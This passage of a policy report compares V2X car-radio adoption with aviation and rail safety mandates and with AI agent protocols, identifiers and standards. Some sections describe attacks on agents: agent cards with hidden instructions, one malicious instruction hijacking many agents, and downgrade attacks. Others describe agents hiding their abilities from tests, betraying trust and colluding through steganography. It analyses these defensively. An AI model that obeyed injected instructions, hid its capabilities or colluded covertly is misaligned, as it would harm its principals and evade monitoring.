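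The 5G Automotive Association (5GAA, 2026), an industry group that had lobbied the FCC for C-V2X, welcomed the plan but objected to its timetable, noting that AIS-230 was still unfinished. It suggested keeping 2028 as a first milestone and setting separate dates for different kinds of vehicle and for new and existing models. It also asked for rules on add-on devices, which could bring older vehicles into the network sooner.

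Motorcycles make V2X harder to deploy in India. *Regulatory Framework for Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Communication* (2026), a response from ARAI, the government's vehicle testing body, says V2X was designed for enclosed four-wheeled vehicles in marked lanes. India has 210 million registered two-wheelers, which weave between lanes and change position constantly. ARAI also warns that V2X equipment from different makers frequently fails to communicate even when each product has passed certification. American researchers had found the same problem in Ann Arbor. ARAI wants joint tests before any large rollout.

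Critics want trials first. Policy Circle's *Vehicle-to-vehicle communication faces an India road test* complains that the ministry has published no evidence from Indian roads about how accurate the warnings are, how often they are false, or how drivers respond. The ministry also has not estimated the cost per vehicle or the share of vehicles that would need radios for substantial benefits. A manoeuvre that software trained elsewhere would treat as dangerous may happen hundreds of times in one Indian city journey, and drivers who hear constant false alarms start to ignore them. Policy Circle also asks who would exclude faulty or dishonest radios from the network, a job the American certificate design gave to its misbehaviour authority.

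These objections are reasonable, but trials cannot settle all of them. A trial can measure false alarms and reaction times, but it cannot easily show what happens when most vehicles have radios, because no such fleet has ever existed. If Indian vehicles last 18 years, the simple fleet calculation suggests that V2V would not cover half of encounters until around 2041, even if the ministry meets its deadline.

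India is also taking up V2X radios and automatic emergency braking in the opposite order from the United States. Autocar India's *MoRTH proposes mandatory emergency braking for all cars from October 2032* (2026) describes a separate draft that would require automatic emergency braking in new car models from October 2030 and in all new cars from October 2032, four years after the other draft would require V2X radios in all new cars.

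### Nobody has a crash record

V2X does not seem to have produced a measured reduction in crashes in any of these countries. The European Commission asked governments what their road technology had achieved, and received little evidence. Finland estimated 20.6% fewer injury crashes on its main roads, but attributed the reduction to traffic management, speed cameras and driver assistance inside cars. Slovenia's motorway deaths fell from 14 to 7 between 2019 and 2024, while serious injuries rose from 44 to 48. Several governments said they could not separate the technology's effect from that of other changes.

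The 45,000 in the title of CARIAD's article is the number of rear-end crashes with injuries in Germany in 2024. The article cites a simulation in which V2X with partial automatic braking prevented 80% of such crashes, which would be 36,000. The technology might achieve that if every car had it and could brake on a received message. With at most 5% of German cars equipped, messages between cars would prevent about 80 crashes a year at the same 80% success rate, too few to detect in national statistics.

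### Aircraft that answer one another

In aviation and railways, governments have put shared safety systems in nearly every vehicle that needs them. Three American systems are the most similar to V2X. TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System) warns airliner pilots of nearby aircraft and gives them instructions to climb or descend. ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast) has each aircraft broadcast its satellite-derived position about once a second, much like a Basic Safety Message. Positive train control stops a train before it passes a red signal or takes a curve too fast.

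| System | Accident behind the rule | First deadline | Final deadline | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS II | Cerritos, California, 1986: an airliner and a small plane collided, killing 82 | End of 1991 | End of 1993 | Airliners with more than 30 seats, and large cargo planes from 2005 |
| ADS-B | None | 1 January 2020 | Unchanged, but some airliners could use older satellite receivers until the end of 2024 | Aircraft in busy airspace, with exceptions |
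| Positive train control | Chatsworth, California, 2008: a commuter train and a freight train collided, killing 25 | End of 2015 | End of 2020 | All 57,536 route miles (92,600 km) that needed it, about 40% of the network |

TCAS did not need a critical mass of users because it works with transponders, which many aircraft already had for air traffic control. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio, receives their altitude, and calculates their distance from the time each reply takes. From 1989, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required altitude-reporting transponders near the busiest airports. The first airline to buy TCAS was therefore protected against almost all the aircraft its planes were likely to meet near those airports, including small planes that would never carry TCAS.

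When both aircraft have TCAS II, they also coordinate. The first to choose a direction sends its choice to the other, which takes the opposite one. Each aircraft has a permanent address that comes with its registration, and if both choose to climb at the same moment, the one with the higher address reverses its choice. A similar rule based on seats prevents deadlock among the dining philosophers.

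In July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people, even though both had working collision-avoidance systems (TCAS) that coordinated with each other. TCAS told the airliner to climb and the cargo plane to descend. A controller who had noticed the danger late told the Russian crew to descend, and they obeyed him, so both planes descended. Pilots had no clear common rule about whether TCAS or the controller took priority. International rules are now explicit that pilots should follow TCAS.

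ADS-B had a harder start because no disaster prompted it. The FAA wanted to depend less on ageing radar and fit more traffic into the sky. It published the rule in 2010 and gave aircraft owners almost ten years to comply. It also provided much of the support that V2X lacked. It had more than 600 ground stations built before the deadline and offered owners of small planes a $500 rebate. Pilots who bought a receiver got free traffic and weather information, which was useful even to the first buyers.

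Aviation also had two incompatible radios, one on the frequency airliners used worldwide and a cheaper one for low-flying small planes. The FAA allowed both and had its ground stations repeat messages from each frequency on the other. This would be difficult for cars, which would need a repeater near every place where two of them might collide.

The FAA also didn't build anything like the V2V certificate system. ADS-B messages are unsigned and normally include the aircraft's registered address, so anyone with a cheap receiver can track a plane, and a skilled attacker can fake one. Regulators could tolerate this partly because controllers can check a suspicious message against radar. Car owners would be less willing than aircraft owners to broadcast a permanent identifying number.

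### The collision over Washington

The exceptions to these rules came under scrutiny after an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional airliner collided on 29 January 2025, at about 300 feet, on the approach to Washington's Reagan National Airport. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died. The jet's TCAS alerted its crew to traffic about 20 seconds before the collision. It did not tell them to climb or descend, because the system withholds those instructions below about 1,000 feet (300 metres), where a sudden manoeuvre could itself cause a crash.

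The helicopter was not broadcasting ADS-B. Since 2019 the FAA has let government aircraft turn it off on sensitive missions, but this was a training flight. The missing broadcast was probably not decisive, because the helicopter had a working ordinary transponder and both the jet's TCAS and the controller's radar detected it.

The larger gap was that the FAA had required aircraft to send ADS-B messages but not to receive them. NHTSA planned something similar for cars when it left the warnings to manufacturers. Five years after the deadline, the jet had no ADS-B receiver to warn its pilots. The National Transportation Safety Board calculated that receivers with alerts would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. The board blamed the FAA above all for placing a helicopter route so close to a runway's approach path, and for relying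 on pilots to see and avoid one another. Better receivers or a different route could have reduced the danger.

### Trains that stop themselves

Safety investigators first called for automatic train control after a collision in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969. Congress did not require railways to install it until about five weeks after the 2008 Chatsworth collision, in which an engineer who had been sending text messages passed a red signal. The law covered main lines that carried passengers or the most dangerous chemicals, and regulators could exempt some lightly used lines.

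The system compares a train's position and speed with the signals and speed limits ahead. It warns the engineer, then brakes if the engineer does not. Railroad companies run locomotives on one another's tracks, so each company's equipment had to work with everyone else's.

Like V2X, it had problems with radio. The law set aside no frequencies, so the freight railways had to buy their own. In 2013 the FCC delayed thousands of antenna poles while it worked out how to review their effects on historic and tribal sites. By 2015 most railways were far from ready, and Congress gave them three more years, and up to two more after that if they had made enough progress.

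During the delay, a speeding Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia in May 2015, killing eight people, and another derailed near DuPont, Washington, in December 2017, killing three. Investigators concluded that positive train control would have prevented both derailments. The railways finished putting the system in place on every mile the law required in late December 2020.

### What the road regulators did not control

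Expected benefits do not explain these outcomes. The Federal Railroad Administration estimated in 2010 that positive train control would cost about 20 times as much as it saved, while NHTSA dropped V2V even though it expected the benefits to be several times the costs.

Part of the difference is that Congress wrote the deadlines for TCAS and positive train control into law, so when the railways fell behind they had to ask Congress for more time. V2V was only an agency's proposal, which the agency could withdraw by itself. One crash that kills 82 people also gets more attention from Congress than tens of thousands of separate road deaths a year.

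ADS-B was adopted without a disaster or a deadline set by Congress. The FAA instead used its control of the airspace. An aircraft without the transmitter can still fly, but it generally cannot go near major airports or above 10,000 feet, so owners who wanted those routes had to buy one, however old their plane was. NHTSA does not build the roads, and it cannot keep a 20-year-old car off a motorway until its owner adds a V2X radio.

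The railways had an even simpler task. About 40 companies had to comply, whereas cars have many millions of separate owners. The companies owned most of the track as well as the trains, so a railway that equipped one line protected its own trains there at once, whatever other railways did.

A road regulator could introduce V2X first where it controls entry. China's draft for commercial vehicles is an example, since their operators need permission to carry passengers or goods. Japan is trying the same idea with a lane. Since March 2025, its ministries have been testing automated lorries that use V2X on three frequency bands in a priority lane on an expressway between Tokyo and Nagoya, as ARIB's *R&D and standardization for 5.9GHz band V2X communication systems and autonomous driving* (2025) describes. If a lane were closed to vehicles without V2X radios, every vehicle in it would be equipped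 from the day it opened, though few vehicles could use it.

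## How far have shared protocols and identifiers for AI agents spread?

Software companies have adopted shared protocols for AI agents much faster than carmakers adopted V2X, and nobody required them to. But the protocols that have spread furthest mainly connect agents to tools, services and one another. There is far less agreement on how an agent should prove whom it works for, or how someone harmed by an agent could find the person responsible for it.

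### One order, four protocols

To order the coffee machine, the café owner's agent first needs to know how much the café can spend. It can find out through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic launched in November 2024 to connect AI applications to outside tools and data. The café's accounting program has an MCP server, software that lists the available tools, what each does and what input it needs. The agent requests the list, picks a tool that shows the account balance, and gets the figure. Without a common protocol, developers would have to build a separate connector between every AI application and every tool. Five applications and 20 tools would need 100 connectors, but with MCP each application and each tool needs only one, or 25 in total.

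Next, the café's agent has to reach the wholesaler, which it can do through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for messages between agents that Google released in April 2025. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) explains how an organisation publishes an "agent card", a file at a standard address on its website that lists its agent's name, skills and contact address. The café's agent downloads the wholesaler's card, and its language model reads the descriptions and decides whether to send the order. A2A lets the wholesaler's agent ask a question partway through a task, but it does not define what "03/04" means, so one of the agents still has to notice that the date is ambiguous.

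If the wholesaler has only a website, the café's agent must use it as a human customer would. Web Bot Auth, a scheme from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, lets an agent identify itself there. The agent signs its requests, much as cars would have signed their safety messages, and the website checks the signature against a public key from the company that operates the agent. This check identifies the operator but reveals nothing about the café owner.

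There are several competing payment protocols. Under OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol, as the company Solenya describes it, the shop creates a checkout session, updates it as the order changes and then completes it. The shop charges the buyer with a token from a payment company such as Stripe, and remains the legal seller. Google's Agent Payments Protocol focuses on proving that the buyer agreed. The café owner signs a "mandate", which either sets limits in advance, such as one coffee machine for up to £2,000, or approves a specific basket at a specific price. If the agent buys something else, the mandate is evidence of what the owner allowed.

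| Protocol | Job in the café's order | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Reads the café's accounts | Nothing by itself, though a server can require a login |
| A2A | Finds the wholesaler's agent and sends the order | Who published the agent card, if the publisher signed it |
| Web Bot Auth | Identifies the agent to the wholesaler's website | Which operator's agent made the request |
| Agent Payments Protocol | Supports the payment | What the buyer authorised |

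The payment protocols come closest to making somebody accountable, because they record the buyer's consent and the seller is known. But they cover only purchases, so they don't apply when an agent leaks a confidential document or overloads a website.

### Many servers, uneven checks

By Anthropic's own count, quoted in the blog post *MCP vs A2A in 2026*, MCP had more than 10,000 active public servers and 97 million monthly downloads of its software kits in December 2025. Downloads are a poor measure of use because automated systems may download the same package every time they rebuild a program.

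Independent researchers have since found 21,643 servers in MCP's public registry in August 2026 (Kraishan, 2026, *Same Name, Different Server*) and 49,562 records on 24 October (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*). The two counts may not be exactly comparable, but the registry was clearly growing fast. Wang and colleagues also drew a random sample of 1,000 servers that could be reached over the internet. They could trace the history of 991, and 581 of those had first appeared in the registry since about late August.

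Many of these servers do not last. The number of unreachable servers in the panel rose from 40 in October to 119 a month later. *Exposed by Design* (2026) confirmed 640 running servers on the public internet in July 2026, and 41.6% of them disappeared within three days.

Estimates of how many servers check who is connecting vary widely. *Exposed by Design* found that 91.8% of the 414 servers it tested lacked OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access without handing over a password. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found that 94.6% of servers on commercial hosting platforms enforced OAuth. Differences between the samples probably explain most of the gap, because servers that require a login are harder to test and commercial platforms often provide the login themselves.

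The random panel gives a better estimate of how many servers require a login. In October, 292 of its 1,000 servers revealed nothing useful without credentials. The true share is probably higher than 29%, because Wang and colleagues never tried to use a tool, and a server may respond to an initial message without a login but require one for everything else.

The login that keeps strangers out of a server does not protect the café from the server itself. Among servers with more than one published version, Kraishan found that 51.1% had changed what they advertised, and 40.6% had done so silently. Another 4.2% had moved their address to a different host while keeping the same name in the registry, and MCP does not tell existing users about such moves. Some of these were probably ordinary changes of hosting company, but the café's agent could not tell such a move from a takeover and might keep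 sending the accounts to a machine the owner had never approved.

Even a popular protocol is hard to change. On 28 July 2026, a revision of MCP removed the opening exchange in which an application and a server agree on how to communicate. In November, 549 servers in the panel answered in a way that showed which version they supported:

| Version supported | Servers in November |
|---|---|
| Old only | 400 |
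| Both | 123 |
| New only | 26 |

An application that used only the new version could communicate with 27% of these servers, and one that used only the old version with 95%. Application makers therefore have to keep supporting the old version, which gives server owners little reason to update. Of the 422 servers that supported only the old version in October and gave a clear answer in November, 27 had added the new one, and 16 of those were under a single domain. This is the "excess inertia" that Farrell and Saloner described, although here developers can support both versions in software.

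### 310 agent cards

A2A has had more success with partners than with public use. According to *MCP vs A2A in 2026*, it launched with more than 50 partner organisations and had over 150 by July 2025. Google gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that manages shared software projects, and IBM merged its rival protocol into A2A in August 2025.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues checked 36.1 million internet domains for agent cards and found 310, or about one for every 116,000 domains. The count misses agents used only on companies' internal networks and cards shared privately, so it is weak evidence of how much businesses use A2A internally. But it suggests that an agent searching the open internet for an unfamiliar company's agent will rarely find one through A2A.

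A2A also makes both authentication and signatures on cards optional. A signature would show who published a card and that nobody had altered it, but the publisher could still lie. Because a language model reads the card, a dishonest publisher can try to manipulate the model before the agents exchange any messages. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe ten such attacks. For example, a card can contain hidden instructions to choose its agent over others, invented accuracy figures, or a claim that a weather assistant also handles cryptocurrency.

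SecCard is a checker that combines fixed rules with a language model's judgement. In a test with attacks planted in real cards, the best model caught 97.0% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless cards. If 100 in every 10,000 cards were malicious, the checker would catch 97 of them but also flag about 168 harmless ones, so most of the agents it rejected would be honest. On a separate set of artificial cards, nine models caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of attacks. The safety of this shared infrastructure therefore depends heavily on agent ability.

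### A number plate for agents

An agent identifier would have to do more than an agent card by leading back to somebody. In the online magazine AI Frontiers, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design from an August 2026 workshop of 25 specialists. Like Chan and colleagues, they compare it to a licence plate.

The café owner is the agent's principal, the legal person for whom it acts. The owner registers the agent with an independent registry, which issues a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". In digital identity systems, "pairwise" usually means that each counterparty sees a different identifier for the same person, so that two shops cannot compare records. OpenID Connect, a standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, suggests calculating one roughly like this:

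*identifier* = H(*website*, *account*, *secret*)

H is a hash function, like the one in the V2V certificate system. The wholesaler always sees the same identifier for the café's agent, but a furniture shop sees a different one, and neither can trace its identifier back to the café. The registry can, because it keeps the link to the principal.

The registry also holds an "agent profile", which would normally include the AI model behind the agent, its evaluations, the company that provides it, the principal's identity, what the agent may do and who gave that permission. The wholesaler decides how much to check. For a bag of coffee beans, it might ignore identity altogether. For a £2,000 machine, it might ask the registry to confirm that the identifier exists and that the agent is allowed to spend that much, but it would not need the owner's name. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive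 data and release it only through a legal process after the agent had caused harm. By contrast, the V2V design never recorded who owned a car.

Hadfield and colleagues do not specify what the registry or the agent would sign, but they expect to build on existing standards for verifiable claims. The registry could, for example, sign a statement linking the identifier to the agent's public key, and the agent could sign each request with its private key. Without the agent's signature, anyone who had seen the identifier could copy it and pose as the agent.

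Copying is a harder problem for agents than for cars, because an agent can be duplicated, split into different versions or merged with another. Hadfield and colleagues want a system that works whether an agent lasts 20 milliseconds or 20 years. They also want it to track each agent's ancestry and permissions, but their article does not explain how.

Suppose the café's agent makes ten copies of itself to collect quotes. If all ten use the same identifier and the same £2,000 limit, they could spend £20,000 between them unless something keeps a running total. If each copy has to register, the registry may not keep up. Alternatively, the original agent could give each copy a credential that names the original, expires within minutes and limits the copy's spending to £200. The wholesaler could then trace the copy to the original and the original to the owner.

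Hadfield and colleagues argue that identifiers are needed because later incidents may be harder to trace than the recent cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In that case, investigators linked the attacking agents to OpenAI. But someone planning an attack has no reason to register, so identifiers deter attackers only if the services they need turn away unregistered agents. Hadfield and colleagues suggest stricter checks for opening bank accounts, renting AI chips and synthesising biological materials. They acknowledge that an agent shut out of ordinary finance could turn to cryptocurrencies, which have no built-in identity checks.

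Even honest users might have reason to worry about what their agents reveal. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, identity consultant Heather Flanagan (2026) imagines an agent looking for a cheap flight that suits its user's medical condition and gets the user to a job interview without the employer finding out. These details could identify the user even without a name. The agent profile in Hadfield and colleagues' design can include a description of the agent's goal, which is the kind of information that concerns Flanagan. Flanagan also notes that a service can often confirm that an agent has permission to do something without knowing who gave that permission.

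### Standards at the end of 2026

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is leading the government's work on agent identity. In a February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST asked how organisations should identify agents, including whether an agent's identity should stay fixed or change with its task. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

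In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* argued that many of the problems are old. People share their passwords with agents, and then nobody can show whether the person or the agent took an action. They also give agents access keys that work for anyone who obtains them and stay valid for months, even if the agent exists for only a few seconds. Within a company, existing standards can fix much of this. OAuth can limit what an agent may do, and SPIFFE gives each running program its own identity. Newer proposals, such as Transaction Tokens, would pass permission down a chain of agents and narrow it at each step.

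Consumers' agents are harder to deal with because a shop has no control over them and may be unable to tell one from a human if the customer has shared a password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops replacements for passwords, is in the early stages of working on credentials that link an agent to its user. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is easier.

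In October, Harold Booth and colleagues (2026) published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the next post in the same series. NIST's posts are guidance that companies don't have to follow.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, discussed agents at its November meeting in San Francisco. Flanagan reports that its OAuth group met with WIMSE, a group working on identity for programs that run across several systems. They considered whether an identifier should refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it, the distinction that matters for the café's ten agents. A separate "Birds of a Feather" session, called AUDIT, dealt with tracing what agents do on someone else's authority. The IETF uses such sessions to explore a subject, often before deciding whether to set up a working group.

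The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, already has two standards that agent protocols and identifiers could build on. Decentralised identifiers let their owners use cryptographic keys to prove control of them, without one central registry. Verifiable credentials are signed digital statements, such as a company's confirmation that a certain agent may buy on its behalf. The W3C designed both for general use before agents became common. It also hosts a community group on agent protocols, but documents from such groups are not W3C standards.

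These building blocks are not yet the usual way to identify agents. *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026), a guest post for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which promotes both W3C standards, compares downloads, development activity and popularity on the code-sharing site GitHub as of 19 November. Developers have largely settled on MCP for tools and A2A for communication, but identity and delegation have many competing approaches and no clear winner. The most downloaded identity scheme, Web Bot Auth, uses neither W3C standard and does not cover delegation. Edwards runs two digital identity companies and so has an interest in presenting the question as open. But the post is more credible because it reports that a simpler rival is ahead of the approach its host promotes.

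### Useful alone, or only together

Chan and colleagues distinguish tools that help their first user from tools that need wide uptake. They also expect adoption to be easier within one organisation than between several, which may choose incompatible systems.

MCP's growth fits this argument. A company can write an MCP server for its own accounts and connect its own agent to it on the same day, without waiting for anyone else. A2A can also work inside one company, but an agent can use it to order from a stranger's agent only if both sides have adopted it. The 310 public cards are about what one would expect at that stage. The comparison with MCP's tens of thousands of entries is rough because MCP has a central registry where developers list their servers.

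The tools that help a lone adopter also have limits. An approval step works only if the user reads the requests. NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which people who get too many requests start to click "allow" without thinking. Attackers already exploit this by sending repeated login prompts until the victim approves one.

Chan and colleagues see two dangers for tools that need wide adoption. Agents that use competing systems cannot work together, but if everyone adopts the same system, they may be stuck with its faults. Chan and colleagues' example of the second danger is the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to announce which internet addresses they can reach. BGP has no built-in way to check that an announcement is true.

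In February 2008, Pakistan's government ordered internet providers to block YouTube. Pakistan Telecom did so by announcing a false route to some of YouTube's addresses, which was meant to apply only within the country. The false route covered 256 of the 1,024 addresses in YouTube's own announcement, and routers choose the route that covers the smaller block. When a larger network passed the false announcement on, traffic for YouTube from much of the world went to Pakistan, and many users could not reach the site for about two hours.

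Engineers later designed a way for holders of internet addresses to sign a record of which network may announce them. Signing is voluntary, and the records took until 2024 to cover about half of the internet's routes. By then, tens of thousands of networks relied on BGP, so nobody could simply replace it.

A2A leaves a similar gap by making signatures optional, but the gap would still be easy to close because there are so few public cards. MCP may already be harder to change, judging by the slow uptake of its July revision.

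Users can also become locked in to a company. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* found that Cloudflare hosted 85.5% of the reachable servers in a small sample of 179 endpoints from only two registries. Cloudflare also sells software that blocks unwanted bots, and it created the most downloaded way for agents to identify themselves. An agent developer that fell out with Cloudflare could lose access to many services at once.

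### Who should build the shared systems?

Alan Chan, the lead author of *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, argues in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* that private companies can supply most agent infrastructure because customers will pay for it. Users want agents they can control, so developers have reason to build spending limits, previews and undo functions. Users also want agents that can deal with websites and other agents, so companies have reason to agree on common protocols.

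The incentive is much weaker for systemic risks, which arise when many agents fail together. If several businesses used the same company's agent to manage their inventory, an attacker could hijack all of those agents with one malicious instruction on a supplier's website. Few customers would pay more for an agent that made such a joint failure less likely. Regulators standardised "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices fall too fast, only after the 1987 stock market crash.

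Chan thinks governments are clearly needed to give companies a way to check official identity documents that agents present. Otherwise, Chan thinks governments should watch whether companies underinvest in security, favour some agents over others, or make their systems incompatible to keep customers before they intervene. Even where companies fail, Chan thinks stronger intervention might not work, because governments may lack the technical skill and users may fear surveillance.

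The record since then partly supports Chan. Anthropic built MCP and Google built A2A, and both gave their protocols to foundations that competitors could join. IBM merged its rival protocol into A2A, which avoided one of the splits Chan worried about. But the weak points researchers have found are mostly in security, where Chan thought incentives might fall short.

Government backing doesn't guarantee success either. In 1988, the US government published a requirement that federal agencies buy network equipment based on OSI, an internationally agreed set of protocols. TCP/IP, which was already in use and easier to get, spread faster, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995. *MCP vs A2A in 2026* concludes that the protocol that ships first and gathers users usually wins, even over one with a better design.

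Hadfield and colleagues also favour starting with industry. They write that their identifier system needs no new law or government body, although a requirement to show identification before renting AI chips would probably need one or the other unless all sellers agreed to it. Some officials want to go further. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, has called for digital identities for agents and said that the government still has no unified system across its agencies.

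### Amazon against Perplexity

Courts already face the question of whether AI agents must identify themselves. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet whose agent can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, accusing it of entering Amazon's systems without permission and disguising the agent as an ordinary Google Chrome browser. Amazon wanted the agent to identify itself so that Amazon could decide whether to let it in. Perplexity replied that the agent acts for the customer and should have the same rights as the customer.

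In March 2026 Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in San Francisco, granted a preliminary injunction that barred the agent from customers' password-protected accounts. She found that Amazon was likely to show that Perplexity had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court paused the order later that month, which let the agent continue. Neither ruling was final.

The judge's reasoning concerned access to password-protected accounts and did not create a general duty for agents to identify themselves. But if higher courts accept it, large websites could require agents to identify themselves before entering, which would give developers a strong reason to adopt a scheme such as Web Bot Auth even without a mandate.

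Websites have good reasons to want agents to identify themselves, such as blocking fraud, but they also have commercial ones. Flanagan notes that an agent that compares prices and pays without seeing an advertisement threatens the business model of some sites. Amazon earns money from advertising and offers its own AI shopping assistant, so it could use identification to turn away competitors as well as fraudsters. Chan wanted governments to monitor this kind of favouritism. A rule that agents must identify themselves would therefore work better with a second rule about when a website may refuse them.

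## Where does the comparison between cars and AI agents break down?

No company decides which cars may use a public road, but an AI agent on the internet often enters a site or service whose owner can turn it away, as Amazon tried to do with Perplexity's shopping agent. Because of differences like this, the V2X record is a good guide to some problems with AI agents but misleading about others.

### Gatekeepers instead of spectrum

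V2V needed radio frequencies that only the FCC could reserve, and Wi-Fi companies wanted the same ones. AI agents exchange messages over the internet, where using one protocol does not prevent the use of another, so their developers can avoid a spectrum dispute like the one that badly damaged V2X.

Platforms control access instead. A marketplace could admit only agents that carry an identifier, as the FAA did with aircraft. The marketplace could also use that power to keep out competitors.

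This became harder on 4 August 2026, when a US federal appeals court overturned the injunction that had barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon customers' accounts. InternetUA's *Компанія Amazon програла у суді справу про заборону інструментів ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters, describes the decision as the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users may lawfully enter online platforms. The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove a breach of the federal anti-hacking law because the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes their view that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". The court left the ruling in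 place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling settles only the injunction and does not require Amazon to make its site work for agents. But a platform that wants agents to identify themselves will probably have to rely more on technical barriers, or on better service for agents that do.

How much a gatekeeper can achieve also depends on where agents meet. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. In the first, one organisation runs every agent, as Anthropic did with its team of 1,000. In the second, several organisations accept common rules, such as a marketplace's terms. In the third, agents meet strangers on the open internet, where nobody can make rules for everyone.

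Cars resemble the second setting. Even without V2X, all drivers are subject to traffic law, and NHTSA had the authority to require cars to carry a radio. Nobody has that authority over all the agents on the open internet. Mandates put shared systems into aircraft and trains, but this lack of authority makes them hardest to apply where unfamiliar agents interact.

### Cheap to join and cheap to fake

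Joining a shared system is far easier for agents than for cars. A V2X radio usually arrives with a new car, and replacing the American fleet takes about 18 years. A developer can add a protocol to an agent with a software update. Even the slow uptake of MCP's July revision was faster than fleet replacement. At the pace between October and November, half of the servers that supported only the old version would support the new one within about a year, or in about two years excluding the one domain that made most of the updates.

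This difference favours shared infrastructure, but it also helps attackers. Under the V2V design, a hacker had to take over a real car to imitate 20 cars. An agent can register thousands of identities for almost nothing, a tactic security researchers call a Sybil attack. Reid and colleagues cite an investigation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which found about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of roughly 88 each.

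In their example, one agent registers four identities, and three of them report good dealings with the fourth, so a buyer who checks the fourth's reputation sees three satisfied customers. If the registry linked each identity to a verified person, it could detect that all four had the same owner and ignore the reviews. But somebody has to verify the person, perhaps from official documents, so a trustworthy identifier requires more than a software update.

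### A language in common

Two cars with incompatible radios cannot exchange messages, but agents without a common protocol can still write to each other in English. The wholesaler's agent can ask whether "03/04" means April. An agent that adopts a protocol before others do therefore loses much less than the first buyer of a V2X radio. Being able to fall back on English favours relying on agents' own ability, and it also lowers the critical mass that a protocol needs.

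Ordinary language leaves gaps, though. Reid and colleagues describe a company assistant that passes on an employee's travel request as a sentence. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A form with an empty box for the departure airport would have made it ask. Forms reduce such misunderstandings but don't end them, because one company can still read a box marked "deadline" as the date of dispatch and another as the date of arrival.

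Attackers can also exploit the fallback. Wibowo and Polyzos (2026), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, describe a downgrade attack, in which a hostile agent pretends it cannot handle a strict format and persuades the other agent to accept free text. Instructions are easier to hide in free text than in a strict format. An agent could refuse anything below a minimum standard, but it would then also turn away some honest agents it doesn't know.

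### What no sensor can measure

A radar can measure a car's position and speed, and the rules in RSS need little more, but no sensor shows who owns an AI agent, what the owner allows it to do, or whether it cheated its last customer. An agent's past behaviour is a poor guide because the other side controls it. In what Reid and colleagues call "last-mile betrayal", an agent builds up trust over many dealings, then defects when the most is at stake.

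Suppose 95% of sellers are honest, and the other 5% deliver small orders but cheat on the first large one. The café's agent places ten small orders with one seller, and all of them arrive. The probability that the seller is honest is still 95%, because both kinds of seller would have delivered. Better reasoning cannot improve that estimate using the ten orders alone. An identifier could help by leading to records of the seller's large orders from other customers, and escrow would limit the loss if the seller cheated anyway.

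Tests have a similar weakness. They can show that an agent is able to do something harmful, but they can't prove that it is unable to if it has a reason to hide the ability. Agents are also poor at spotting liars. Reid and colleagues cite a benchmark based on Werewolf, a party game in which players try to find hidden enemies in their group. Agents in the deceiving role won 70% of the games, although the game is roughly even for competent human players. This difference from cars favours shared infrastructure, because skill can make an agent more suspicious but cannot replace identification.

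### When lying pays

Two drivers on a collision course both want to avoid the crash, so neither gains by misreporting their position. The V2V design therefore had to guard mainly against hackers and faulty equipment. In trade, the wholesaler profits from calling an old machine new, so the café needs something that makes lying less profitable, such as escrow or a reputation that the seller cannot erase by registering again.

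Collusion is harder to stop because the companies that run the agents benefit from it. A retailer that notices its pricing agent has stopped undercutting rivals has little reason to intervene. Reid and colleagues therefore give much of this task to the marketplace operator, which they say should require all sellers to monitor their agents and should watch prices across the whole market.

They distinguish collusion that agents discuss openly from two kinds that are harder to find. In tacit collusion, each agent learns from the others' prices that undercutting is unprofitable. In steganographic collusion, agents hide signals in ordinary text, or in the size and timing of their bids. A monitor that reads messages would catch the open kind but miss tacit collusion, which involves no messages. Blocking messages would not be enough, since *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* found that copies of one model can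 often match each other's choices without communicating. The difference in motives favours infrastructure that enforces rules over infrastructure that only carries messages.

### Many copies of one driver

Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently, but agents that run the same model can make the same mistake at the same time. Waymo's cars did this when they flooded the company's staff with requests during the San Francisco blackout.

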